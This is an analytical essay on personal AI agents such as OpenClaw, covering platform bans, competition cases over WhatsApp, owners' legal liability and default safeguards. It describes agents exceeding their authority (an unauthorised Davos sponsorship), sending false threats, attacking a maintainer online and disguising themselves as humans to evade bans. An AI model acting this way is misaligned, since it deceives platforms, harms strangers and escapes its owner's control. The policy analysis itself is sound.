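Google suspended customers for using OpenClaw with its Gemini models. Many OpenClaw users had connected through their Antigravity login, which gave them a subsidised price. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* reports that this use strained the system and made the service worse. The developer DeepakNess quotes Google's explanation that outside software "severely degrades the experience" for legitimate users. Google recommends that OpenClaw users use its developer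 services instead.

Anthropic has changed its position several times. From 4 April 2026, subscribers could no longer use their plan's allowance for OpenClaw, but they could still use it with the same login by paying extra, according to an email that a subscriber posted in *Tell HN*. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* attributes the block partly to the fact that Anthropic designs its own tools to reuse text the model has already processed, which makes requests cheaper to serve. In May, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside tools, worth 20 to 200 dollars depending on the plan. It paused that change on 15 June, so use through outside apps still counts against the ordinary allowance, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026).

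An owner may not know which agents she can run on her subscription. Anthropic forbids outside developers to send requests through their users' subscriptions, yet under the June notice, use through outside apps counts towards the limits. A private agent built with Anthropic's own developer kit seems to be allowed, because the company describes its limits as meant for ordinary individual use of that kit. OpenClaw's status is harder to work out from the two pages.

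These limits do little for the people an agent contacts. If Ruth switches from her subscription to a pay-per-use key, her agent can send the keeper the same threat, and the provider earns more from it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) is more relevant to the keeper. Since 12 November, the company's usage policy has included a section on deceptive campaigns and artificial activity, which covers attempts to obscure who is behind a message, whether for political or commercial purposes. Anthropic had found state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using its models to run networks of fake accounts. The section's wording could stretch to one hobbyist's agent with an invented human name, but it is unclear whether it applies.

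### Advertising and rival assistants

Amazon earned 19.8 billion dollars from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. PPC Land explains that agents threaten this revenue because an agent that fetches a product page and completes the purchase may never display the sponsored products that a person would have scrolled past. Comet's assistant loads ordinary pages, including the adverts, but there may be no person looking at them, and advertisers are unlikely to keep paying to reach a program.

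Shops also lose contact with their customers. If Ruth tells her agent that she needs a kettle and the agent picks the shop, the company that supplies the agent learns what she wants and has some influence over where she buys it. The shop does little more than store and ship the kettle. Shops therefore have good reason to offer agents of their own, and many do.

Besides Rufus, Amazon has Buy for Me, a feature that buys goods for its customers from other companies' websites. EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* cites Buy for Me as an example of the technology that eBay now forbids. Amazon is therefore sending an agent to other companies' websites while reserving the right to refuse their agents on its own. Meta, whose agent Muse can no longer shop at Amazon, had itself tried to keep rival assistants out of WhatsApp.

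eBay's exceptions are informative. Its instructions for the shopping-cart part of the site turn away every automated agent except Google's shopping bot, as CX Network reports, while other instructions name companies including Perplexity and Anthropic. Google's bot may well be better behaved, and Google sends eBay a lot of shoppers. Either could explain the exception, but only the former has anything to do with protecting members.

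A shop can want both advertising income and fewer mistaken orders, so a commercial motive doesn't make a rule a pretext, though it makes the shop's own account of why it needs the rule weak evidence. Competition can help where customers can easily leave. When Anthropic stopped subscribers from running OpenClaw on their plans, OpenAI allowed it on ChatGPT subscriptions, and Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described the May credit scheme as another opportunity for OpenAI. An owner can switch models in a few minutes, but leaving WhatsApp is much harder because her friends would have to leave too.

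### WhatsApp and the competition authorities

Businesses that want software to send and answer WhatsApp messages on a large scale use a paid interface from Meta. In October 2025, Meta changed the interface's terms to exclude companies whose main offering is a general-purpose AI assistant. Companies already using it had until 15 January 2026 to comply. An airline could still have a language model answer questions about luggage, because the model is incidental to its business. OpenAI and Microsoft could no longer offer ChatGPT and Copilot as WhatsApp contacts, while Meta kept its own assistant, Meta AI, in the app.

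Meta argued that chatbots strained systems it had built for businesses to talk to their customers, and that people could find the same assistants in app stores and on the web. The claim about strain, which Google also made about Antigravity, may be true, but it isn't a reason to allow a busy airline bot while excluding a little-used assistant.

The Italian competition authority had been investigating Meta since July 2025 over how it built Meta AI into WhatsApp. In November the authority extended the case to the new terms. In December it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy while the investigation continued, because it was concerned that rivals could suffer serious and irreparable damage in the meantime. Meta then exempted Italian phone numbers from the exclusion.

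The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December 2025, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. On 9 February 2026, it told Meta that it intended to impose its own temporary measures because, in its preliminary view, Meta had probably abused a dominant position. In March, Meta offered to admit rival assistants in Europe for a year if they paid a fee for each message. The company behind Poke, a personal assistant used by text message, had complained to the authorities about the exclusion, and it also objected to the fee. At that point, neither authority had decided whether Meta had broken competition law.

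If the trouble with chatbots is the load they create, a fee that covers the cost of carrying their messages solves it. A fee well above that cost would keep rivals out almost as effectively as a ban, especially as Meta AI has no outside company to pay. The size of the fee Meta offered is therefore better evidence of its reasons than the offer itself.

Owners of self-built agents would gain little directly if Meta lost. The cases are about companies that offer an assistant to the public through WhatsApp's business interface. Someone who links OpenClaw to a personal WhatsApp account is bound by the terms for personal accounts, which neither authority has challenged.

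### Why a blanket ban rewards hiding

A ban on agents affects honest and secretive owners differently. In an invented example, Ruth wants her agent to do a task worth 10 to her on a platform that bans agents. If the agent declares itself, the platform blocks it 90% of the time and takes no further action, so she gets 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average.

The agent could instead pass itself off as Ruth. The platform then catches it only 10% of the time, but when it does, Ruth loses 30, perhaps because she can't use her account for a while. On average she gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, which is six times what she gets if the agent is honest.

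Now the platform opens a registered route that admits 95% of the agents that declare themselves. Declaring is then worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, much more than hiding. It would still be worth more than hiding at any admission rate above 60%.

The platform could also keep its ban and make hiding riskier. With everything else unchanged, it would have to either raise the penalty for getting caught from 30 to more than 80 or catch more than 22.5% of hidden agents. Better detection is worth having in any case, but harsher penalties would also fall on customers the platform mistakes for agents.

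The example leaves out several factors. Ruth could do the task by hand. Many owners would refuse to deceive a platform whatever they stood to gain, and others would be too afraid of losing an account that holds ten years of messages. Registering takes time and means handing over information. The platform may lose advertising income with every agent it admits, so it could favor the ban even if the ban catches few agents. Detection rates also change, because the makers of agents learn how their agents are detected.

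The most serious omission is harm to other people. The 10 is Ruth's gain, and a seller who has to take back a lens may lose more than she gains. In that case, the number of tasks that get through matters. If every owner hides their agent, the ban lets through 90% of tasks, compared with 95% under registration, so the seller is hardly better protected and the platform can no longer tell which orders came from agents. If nobody hides, the ban stops 90% of tasks and protects the seller well. If half the owners hide their agents and half declare them, it stops half. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on how many owners would disguise their agents, which nobody has measured.

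Even if honest agents labelled themselves, other programs could still easily forge the label. PPC Land notes that Amazon relies on a line of text that any program can copy, and that Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, has been promoting cryptographic signatures instead. Amazon has to rely on its rules against imitating human typing and solving puzzles to make up for the weak label.

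### How platforms enforce their terms

Suspended customers have posted appeals on Google's developer forum that show how the company enforces its terms. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a subscriber reproduced a letter from Google's support staff. The staff confirmed that using the subscriber's login in "open claw" for testing had broken the terms, cited a "zero tolerance policy" and refused to reverse the suspension from Antigravity and related coding tools.

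Other appeals came from people who said they had meant no harm or done nothing wrong. One customer, in *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)*, admitted using OpenClaw but said they hadn't known it was against the rules. Another, in *Appeal for Account Suspension*, denied ever using OpenClaw or any similar tool and suspected that an automated system had made a mistake. That denial may be untrue, and customers who deserved their suspension have less reason to write in, so the appeals don't measure how often Google suspends customers by mistake. Still, it is hard to see how innocent customers could prove they had never used a piece of software.

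The broad wording of Google's terms, which forbid using Antigravity "in connection with products not provided by us", makes matters worse. In *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI*, a developer described a private tool that only starts Google's own program and reads its output, without accessing the login. The developer pointed out that the clause could be read to cover any launcher, including the command window built into ordinary programming software. When someone in *Explanation regarding the suspension of my account* asked why using OpenClaw would lead to a ban, the answer was a quotation from the terms.

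Anthropic dealt with a similar cost problem by telling subscribers the date of the change and offering a way to pay. This was unpopular, but customers kept their accounts. The comparison suggests that Google could have controlled its costs without suspending accounts, although suspensions were probably quicker.

Amazon's best-known actions have been against other companies, Perplexity and Meta, but its disputes with customers may stay private. Since 14 August 2026, Amazon's conditions have required nearly all of these disputes to go to private arbitration, where a single arbitrator decides each case and the result doesn't bind anyone else. A customer must first contact customer service, submit a formal notice and negotiate for 60 days. Customers can still go to a small claims court if their dispute qualifies. If Amazon closes a hundred accounts for using agents, arbitrators could interpret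 the agent rules differently in each case, and later customers wouldn't learn how they ruled.

More bans are likely. After the August ruling, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, advised retailers to explicitly prohibit automated agents in their terms, improve their bot detection and keep records of warnings, blocks and harm to support future claims. This is sensible advice for a company that expects to go to court. But it doesn't include a way in for agents that are willing to declare themselves, so a retailer that does only what it recommends will create the same incentives as in Ruth's example.

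### Telling protection from exclusion

A term that protects members should regulate what an agent does, whoever built it. A limit on orders per hour or a ban on unsolicited messages can apply to Rufus and Comet alike, and a seller who has a lens returned doesn't care which company's agent ordered it. If a platform lets its own agent do something it forbids outside agents to do, it should be able to point to a difference in behaviour. There may be one, because a platform can correct its own agent overnight and check exactly what the customer asked for, and it can't do either with OpenClaw.

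Platforms could also publish how often agents' orders end in a return, a complaint or a report of a stolen account, compared with people's orders for similar goods. eBay could collect these figures by admitting a limited number of declared agents for a few months. A platform that bans all agents can't make the comparison properly, because the agents it knows about are mostly the ones it caught.

Whether individual developers can get permission for their agents also matters. eBay allows agents that have its express permission, but this is little use to a hobbyist unless eBay publishes its conditions, explains refusals and allows appeals. Requirements that only a large company could meet would have much the same effect as limiting access to companies eBay had chosen.

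Meta can test its argument that rival assistants strain WhatsApp's systems, because it had to keep serving them on Italian numbers after shutting them out in many other countries. It can compare delays, outages and complaints in Italy with those elsewhere over the same weeks. Clearly worse figures in Italy would be good evidence that the chatbots burden other users. If the figures were no different, strain would be a poor reason for keeping the chatbots out.

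## The view that the owner should pay for what the agent does

A platform can close an agent's account, but that doesn't compensate anyone the agent has already harmed. Ruth's agent might frighten the guesthouse keeper in Porto into sending 180 euros he doesn't owe, or just make him spend a morning going through his old records. The agent can't make up the loss, because it owns nothing. Courts can't order software to pay damages, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out, so unless a person or a company pays, the keeper bears the loss himself.

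People who think Ruth should pay argue that she ran the agent for her own benefit, decided what it could do and could have switched it off, while the keeper did none of this. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites a similar principle from the law on human agents, that people who choose to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice. Ruth didn't foresee this particular email, but she could have foreseen that an agent with access to her mail and no approval step would eventually send something false.

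Existing law supports only parts of this view. *Agentic AI Part II*, an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, says it is unsettled in the United States who is responsible for an AI agent's actions, and predicts that courts will rely on familiar legal categories. Each category requires the harmed person to prove something different.

### Deals the agent makes

An agent can commit its owner to a contract. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, a program can form a contract with a person or with another program. Two programs can do so "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (West Virginia Legislature, *Automated transaction*). According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and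 using the machine.

Suppose Ruth's agent agrees by email to sell her bicycle for 300 dollars. To enforce the deal, the buyer must show that the messages amount to an agreement and that both sides were willing to deal electronically. A court can infer that willingness from their behaviour. Under section 9, the buyer must also show that the agent's messages were Ruth's act. According to the official comment, what a person's software does counts as that person's act, as when a computer orders stock because supplies are low. The buyer can use any evidence to connect the messages to Ruth, which is easy if they came from her own address but hard if they came from an account not linked to her.

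Section 10 covers mistakes and favours the person dealing with the agent. If the buyer types 3,000 instead of 300 and the agent gives him no chance to correct the error, he can get out of the deal. He has to tell Ruth promptly, return what he received and not have benefited from it. Ruth can't remove this protection in her terms. When her own agent makes the mistake, she has no equivalent right and must rely on the general law of mistake, which may help her if the buyer had reason to know something was wrong.

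Sometimes the person dealing with an agent will have good reason to know that its owner would not approve. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost over 1,000 dollars and gave away a PlayStation 5. Someone who talks an agent into handing over a games console can hardly believe that its owner wanted this.

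The problem is harder when the other side is honest. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a case the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that such a general request shouldn't authorise a five-figure payment. But the businessman on the other side had presumably seen only the agent's acceptance, not Heyneman's instructions. If owners could cancel deals by pointing to private instructions, nobody could safely make a deal with an agent.

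When a human representative makes a deal, courts ask whether something the employer did led the other side to reasonably believe that the representative had authority. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a 2006 case in which a man with an email address at a company's domain bought old railway cars for scrap, and his cheque for about 116,000 dollars bounced. The seller tried to make the company pay. The court refused, because otherwise even a night watchman with a company address could commit the company to anything. By the same reasoning, an account labelled as Ruth's assistant shows a connection with her, but not that she will pay for whatever it orders.

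None of this helps the guesthouse keeper, who never made a deal with Ruth or her agent. He has to rely on tort law.

### Why a program is not an "agent" in law

Employers have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If this rule covered software, the keeper would need to show only that the agent had acted wrongly while doing Ruth's business. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship between persons who both consent to it. DeMott, who led its drafting, concludes that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. Legally, a program is its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

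Treating the agent as a tool also denies Ruth an excuse that employers have. Employers needn't pay for what an employee does on a "frolic", an outing that has nothing to do with the job. According to DeMott, a malfunctioning program isn't on a frolic, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction. But people don't automatically pay for all the harm their tools cause. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may owe nothing. If the agent is a tool, the keeper has to show that Ruth herself was at fault.

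Some scholars would make it easier for him. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) suggests that courts could extend the employer's rule to AI agents acting for their users. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one shouldn't reduce a person's duty of care. If a secretary had sent the threat while working through Ruth's bookings, Ruth might well have had to pay. On Ayres and Balkin's principle, the keeper shouldn't be worse off because Ruth used software instead. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, sees no need for a fundamental change in the law, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

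Yao would hold fewer owners liable. Yao compares someone who gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the means to a client who hires an independent contractor, and clients generally don't pay for their contractors' wrongs. If the agent abandons the goal altogether, Yao would apply the frolic rule that DeMott rejects. The user would then owe nothing, and the developer would be liable for a defective product.

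Yao wants the loss to fall on whoever built or deployed an agent with too few limits. This suits a commercial agent better than one Ruth built, because she set most of her agent's limits herself. Kolt warns against tying liability too closely to control, as agency law does, because owners could then avoid paying by not controlling their agents. Under such a rule, an owner who reads every draft would be worse off than one who reads none.

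### The excuse that the AI acted alone

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The advice was wrong, and the airline refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 316*, 2025).

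The decision gives little support to an owner who tries to treat an agent as a separate person. It is less useful to a stranger, because Moffatt won on the basis that he had reasonably relied on a careless statement on the airline's own website. The keeper isn't Ruth's customer, and if he ignores the demand he hasn't relied on it. The decision also came from a tribunal that handles small claims and whose decisions don't bind other courts.

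In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, individual lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then defended it when others questioned whether the decisions existed. Yao explains that the judge faulted the lawyers for failing to check the material and sanctioned them. However, Ruth owes a guesthouse no duty comparable to the special duties lawyers owe a court.

California has since ruled out the excuse by statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. On 13 October 2025, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, welcomed its signing in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers people who only use AI, so it applies to Ruth as much as to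 a large company.

The Senate analysts knew of no defendant who had used the excuse successfully, so the law may change few outcomes. Technology industry opponents and the California Chamber of Commerce feared the law would keep out any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Lawmakers responded by stating that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and show that others were at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

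AB 316 doesn't make Ruth liable for anything. The keeper still has to prove his case, and she can still argue that no reasonable person would have expected the email, or that the model's provider was partly to blame. Saying "I couldn't have foreseen what it would do" is close to saying "it acted by itself", which is the defense AB 316 bars, so courts will have to decide how far to accept arguments about foreseeability.

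### Careless set-up and supervision

To win a negligence claim, the keeper must show that Ruth owed him a duty of care, that she took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused his loss. The loss must also be of a foreseeable kind.

Under the Restatement, people must pay for harm caused by their negligence in choosing, training, keeping on or supervising a human agent, and Kolt proposes a comparable rule for AI. Ruth might have been careless in picking a cheap model that often misreads documents, writing vague instructions or letting the agent send mail without her approval. If the agent had already sent one false demand and she left it running unchanged, the case against her would be much stronger.

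Most of the evidence would be on Ruth's computer. Yao wants courts to rely mainly on the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, actions and approvals. Yao suggests that courts could count a missing log against whoever controlled the logging, who is usually the owner if the agent is self-built. Without such a rule, Ruth might do better in court by keeping no records.

Foreseeability is less of an obstacle to holding owners liable than it may seem. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects AI developers to argue that they couldn't have predicted the exact chain of events that led to an injury, and thinks that accepting this argument would misplace responsibility. The same reasoning applies to owners. Anyone could have predicted that the agent would misread something, even if nobody could have predicted that it would misread one particular booking from Porto.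 Kolt goes further and doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

The kind of harm may be a bigger obstacle to making the owner pay. An agent that sends email causes mostly worry and financial loss, and American courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for worry or purely financial loss when nobody was injured and nothing was damaged.

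### How much checking is reasonable

Courts sometimes judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Ruth's agent sends 200 messages a week and one in 10,000 causes $5,000 of harm. The expected loss is 200 ÷ 10,000 × $5,000 = $100 a week, or 50 cents a message. The agent would send a harmful message about once every 50 weeks, so Ruth could easily go months without noticing a problem.

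In this example, the time Ruth spends approving messages is worth 30 dollars an hour, a 30-second glance catches 40% of the harm in the messages she checks, and two minutes of proper reading catches 80%. Of the 200 messages in the example, 20 demand money, accuse someone or commit her to something, and these account for 90 of the 100 dollars of harm.

| What Ruth checks each week | Cost of her time | Harm prevented | Harm remaining | Time plus remaining harm |
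|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| All 200 messages, 30 seconds each | $50 | $40 | $60 | $110 |
| All 200 messages, two minutes each | $200 | $80 | $20 | $220 |
| The 20 riskiest, two minutes each | $20 | $72 | $28 | $48 |

On these numbers, an owner is careless not to read the 20 risky messages but can reasonably let the rest go out unread, because checking every message costs more than it saves. The demand to the keeper was one of the risky ones. The keeper would still have to show that Ruth would have noticed the error if she had read the demand, and she might have missed it if she had forgotten the booking herself.

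The example also shows why it matters who pays. Ruth has no financial reason to spend 20 dollars' worth of her time protecting strangers if they bear the whole 100 dollars, but she does if she has to pay it herself.

The answer depends heavily on the error rate. If fewer than one message in 36,000 did serious harm, even the selective check would cost more than it saved. Owners don't know their agents' error rates, and a model update can change them suddenly. A court is therefore more likely to ask whether Ruth had a sensible approval step for risky messages than to do this calculation.

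### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, the keeper would need to show that the agent was Ruth's, that it caused his loss and that the law applies strict liability to such agents. He wouldn't have to prove that Ruth was careless.

One such category is abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. *Insuring emerging risks* describes these as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Personal agents fit this description poorly because they are becoming common, most of their mistakes are minor, and an approval step prevents many of them.

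The rules on animals are a closer match. Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a wild animal pays for the harm it does even without proof of carelessness, but a dog's owner does so only if she knew the dog was dangerous. Like a dog, an agent acts without needing instructions at every step, and its owner can restrain it. A similar rule would make Ruth pay without proof of carelessness once she knew that her agent had sent a false demand. But past good behaviour is a weaker excuse for an agent's owner, because an agent can change as soon as its owner switches models, while a dog that has behaved well for five years will probably go on doing so.

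Strict liability would also affect how much Ruth uses the agent. In the example, each risky message takes a dollar's worth of her time to read and still causes 90 cents of expected harm afterwards. Under negligence law, a careful owner isn't liable for that harm, so she will send a demand that is worth $1.50 to her. Under strict liability she is, which brings her total cost to $1.90, so she won't send it. This is the best argument for strict liability, because a careful owner can still send far too many messages. The argument against it is that owners who feared large, unpredictable claims would also give up some useful messages.

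In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) would extend strict liability to criminal law, so that users could be guilty of an agent's crime without intending it if the crime resulted from a commonly known risk. That seems harsh for someone who was asleep, and Ruth can't insure against a criminal record the way she can against having to pay for the keeper's loss.

### False statements that nobody read

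Suppose the agent carries out its threat and posts a review accusing the keeper of stealing deposits. To win a defamation suit against Ruth, he has to show that the review made a false factual claim about him, that other people saw it, that Ruth was responsible for publishing it and that she was at fault. He usually also has to show harm to his reputation. The original email probably wouldn't support a claim, because only he received it.

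The difficulty is proving fault. In the United States, a public figure must prove that the person responsible knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ruth never saw the review, so she didn't know it was false. Recklessness generally requires serious doubts about a statement, and she could hardly have doubted a text she hadn't seen. A politician could therefore be harmed by an agent's false statement and have no claim against its owner. The keeper has an easier case if he counts as a private person, because he can usually win by showing that the owner was careless, for example in letting an agent post reviews unread.

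Ayres and Balkin would hold people who use AI to the standard of a reasonable person. They argue that the law considers a speaker's actual state of mind partly so that fear of liability doesn't lead people to censor themselves, and that a program has no such fear. They would treat a user as acting with knowledge or recklessness if the user designed a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure. Other users would have to take reasonable steps to check damaging claims before spreading them.

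This works well for someone who reads a chatbot's answer and decides to publish it. Owners of personal agents may never make that decision, only the earlier one to let the agent post. Yao would therefore look at how much freedom the owner knowingly gave the agent and whether the owner ignored warning signs, including in the case of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer online.

A court could also look for intent in the agent's own conduct. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, this approach would attribute the conduct to a person or company without treating the system as a legal person. In a defamation case, it could help a politician who otherwise has no claim. But it would give Ruth a state of mind she never had, and the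 rule on public figures exists to protect people who make honest mistakes. It seems fairer to her to ask whether she was reckless to let the agent post about named people at all.

### Owners who cannot pay, and insurance

A judgment against someone with no savings is worth little. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. With a self-built agent, these may be different parties. Ruth could have prevented the email by adding an approval step, but the company that supplies her model has far more money.

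Owners who can't pay also have less reason to be careful. If Ruth could pay at most 1,000 dollars towards a harm of 5,000, her expected loss in the example would fall from 100 dollars a week to 20. Reading the risky messages would then save her only 14.40 dollars but cost her 20, so she would stop reading them, although the strangers would lose as much as before.

Insurance can fill part of this gap. To cover all the harm, an insurer would need to charge Ruth about 5,200 dollars a year if she checked nothing, or 1,456 dollars if she read the risky messages, plus its own costs. Few people would pay the higher premium for a hobby. The lower premium would give her a reason to check, provided that the insurer could tell whether she did.

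Ordinary household policies may not help, because they typically cover injuries and damaged property rather than a stranger's wasted time or lost income. Insurers also face uncertain law, and Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, singles out foreseeability and causation as the difficult points. Insurers have few past losses to base a price on, too. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, reports that a public record of AI agent incidents listed only 59 since July 2025, and that half of them took at least 70 days to come to light.

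Insurers can exclude risks they can't price. If household policies excluded harm caused by AI, the keeper could claim only against Ruth's savings. Lawmakers could make cover compulsory, as they do for cars, but a personal agent may have nothing like a number plate to show who owns it.

### Owners who cannot be found

If the email came from an unlinked account, the keeper doesn't know whom to sue. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that enforcement matters more than whether an AI agent counts as a legal person. For two thousand years, the law has treated some nonhuman things as persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Human officeholders acted for each of them, and courts could find, question and replace those people, but an AI agent may act with no identifiable person behind it.

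Failing to catch some owners is no reason to excuse the rest, but liability, like a platform's ban, gives owners a reason to hide. A court can sometimes order an email provider to reveal who opened an account, but the lawyer will probably cost more than the victim lost. Making owners pay therefore works much better if other rules make agents traceable.

### Harms too small to sue over

Moffatt could bring a claim for about 800 dollars because the tribunal was cheap to use and the airline had a known address. To claim for a wasted morning, the keeper would have to find Ruth and then work out which country's courts and laws apply.

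Many small harms need only a quick apology and a modest payment. Vogel wants companies to decide in advance who will investigate an assistant's mistakes and how to compensate its users. The keeper isn't a user, and no company is responsible for a self-built agent, but Ruth could make a similar promise herself. Her agent's messages could include a contact address that she checks and an offer to correct errors and repay any costs. However, the owners who would do this probably cause the least trouble.

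A legislature could also fix a sum for each unlawful message, so that recipients don't have to prove their losses. American law already allows people to claim 500 dollars for an unlawful junk fax. At that rate, if Ruth's agent made the same mistake with 200 guesthouses, she would owe 100,000 dollars for 200 wasted mornings. Limiting her liability to 500 dollars for the whole mistake would protect her from ruin, but each guesthouse keeper would get only 2.50 dollars.

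## The view that suppliers of models and agent software should carry duties

People who favour duties for suppliers want agent software to hold every demand for money until the user approves it, because a few organisations set the defaults that everyone else runs. With that step, Ruth might have caught the mistake before her agent sent the first of its 200 messages to guesthouse keepers. A fixed payment for each unlawful message compensates the keepers only after the messages have gone out.

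Supporters of this view doubt that hobbyists can judge the risk. Ruth doesn't know how often her model misreads a booking, and experts have trouble too. NYU's *OpenClaw's an AI Sensation, But Its Security a Work in Progress* quotes the security researcher Justin Cappos on AI agents: "We don't understand why they do what they do." Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reports that OpenClaw claimed more than three million users by April. Even if a tenth of them changed a risky default setting, more than 2.7 million would still have it.

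Gardhouse and colleagues point out that software companies in the United States have shifted the management of risk onto users, which works badly when users lack practical control. Ruth can edit every setting in OpenClaw, but that gives her little practical control if she doesn't know which settings matter.

Suppliers may also neglect harm to strangers unless someone makes them address it. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. The developers focused more on risks to the product, such as poor performance or losing users, than on wider harms. They hesitated over safeguards that delayed a release or seemed to be someone else's job. These developers work for one large company, mostly on business products. Volunteers on a free framework may have different priorities, but they have even less contact with the people their users'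 agents write to.

### Which safeguards come switched on

The usual proposals are approval before an agent sends messages or makes payments, limits on how much it can send or spend, narrow permissions, logs, a working stop control, and disclosure by default. Meta's Muse and OpenClaw differ considerably on the first few.

| Safeguard | OpenClaw | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before emailing or buying | A template advises it, but nothing enforces it | The agent must ask its user |
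| Access to mail | Depends on the password or token the owner supplies | The user chooses between reading only and sending too |
| Check on what leaves the machine | The owner has to add one | A supervising agent must approve it |
| Stopping the agent | The owner shuts it down or cancels its tokens | The user can disconnect a service at any time |

OpenClaw has loosened at least one default. Its "exec approvals" govern commands that the agent runs directly on the owner's computer, such as deleting a folder or starting a script that sends mail. In January, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), the software refused a command that needed the owner's approval if it had no way to ask for it. According to a later version of *Exec approvals*, commands run without any approval by default, which OpenClaw calls "YOLO" mode, so an owner who wants to be asked must change the settings.

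The default for incoming messages is stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Security and access control*, a stranger who writes to an agent on WhatsApp gets only a pairing code, and the agent doesn't process the message. This makes it harder for strangers to plant instructions, but someone who writes to complain may also get only a code.

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox (a closed-off area for running untrusted code) but left it off by default. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that the new store for passwords and keys doesn't encrypt them. NVIDIA offers a stricter add-on called NemoClaw, which lets the agent contact only listed services unless the owner approves another. The list in NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) includes Telegram, so the add-on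 could keep an agent off an unfamiliar booking site but wouldn't stop it from sending a false accusation on Telegram.

A stop control has to work while the agent is in the middle of a task. The security firm Trail of Bits found 24 flaws in OpenClaw, two of them serious, and the project has fixed those it could act on, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). One lesson of the audit was that withdrawing an agent's access should also affect tasks already under way. If Ruth wakes up when her agent has written to 60 of the 200 guesthouses, withdrawing its access should stop it from writing to the other 140.

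Sending limits would help even if she stayed asleep. With a cap of ten messages a day to new addresses, the same mistake would reach only ten guesthouses overnight. A cap also doesn't depend on judging which messages are risky, so it works even when the model fails to detect a problem.

OpenClaw stores transcripts of its sessions (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, 2026). These could serve as a log, but they are stored on Ruth's computer and may contain other people's private messages. The template includes an instruction for the agent to speak as itself in group chats, which is a weaker form of disclosure than a label that the software attaches to every message.

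OpenAI runs its own persistent agents in a sandbox, with automatic review, monitoring and a separate identity for each agent. So even a company with a security department doesn't rely on the person in charge of an agent to notice every problem. Hobbyists usually get less of this help, although they need it more.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

Disclosure is the one item on the list that European law already requires of some suppliers. Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July extended the deadlines for high-risk systems but didn't postpone this duty.

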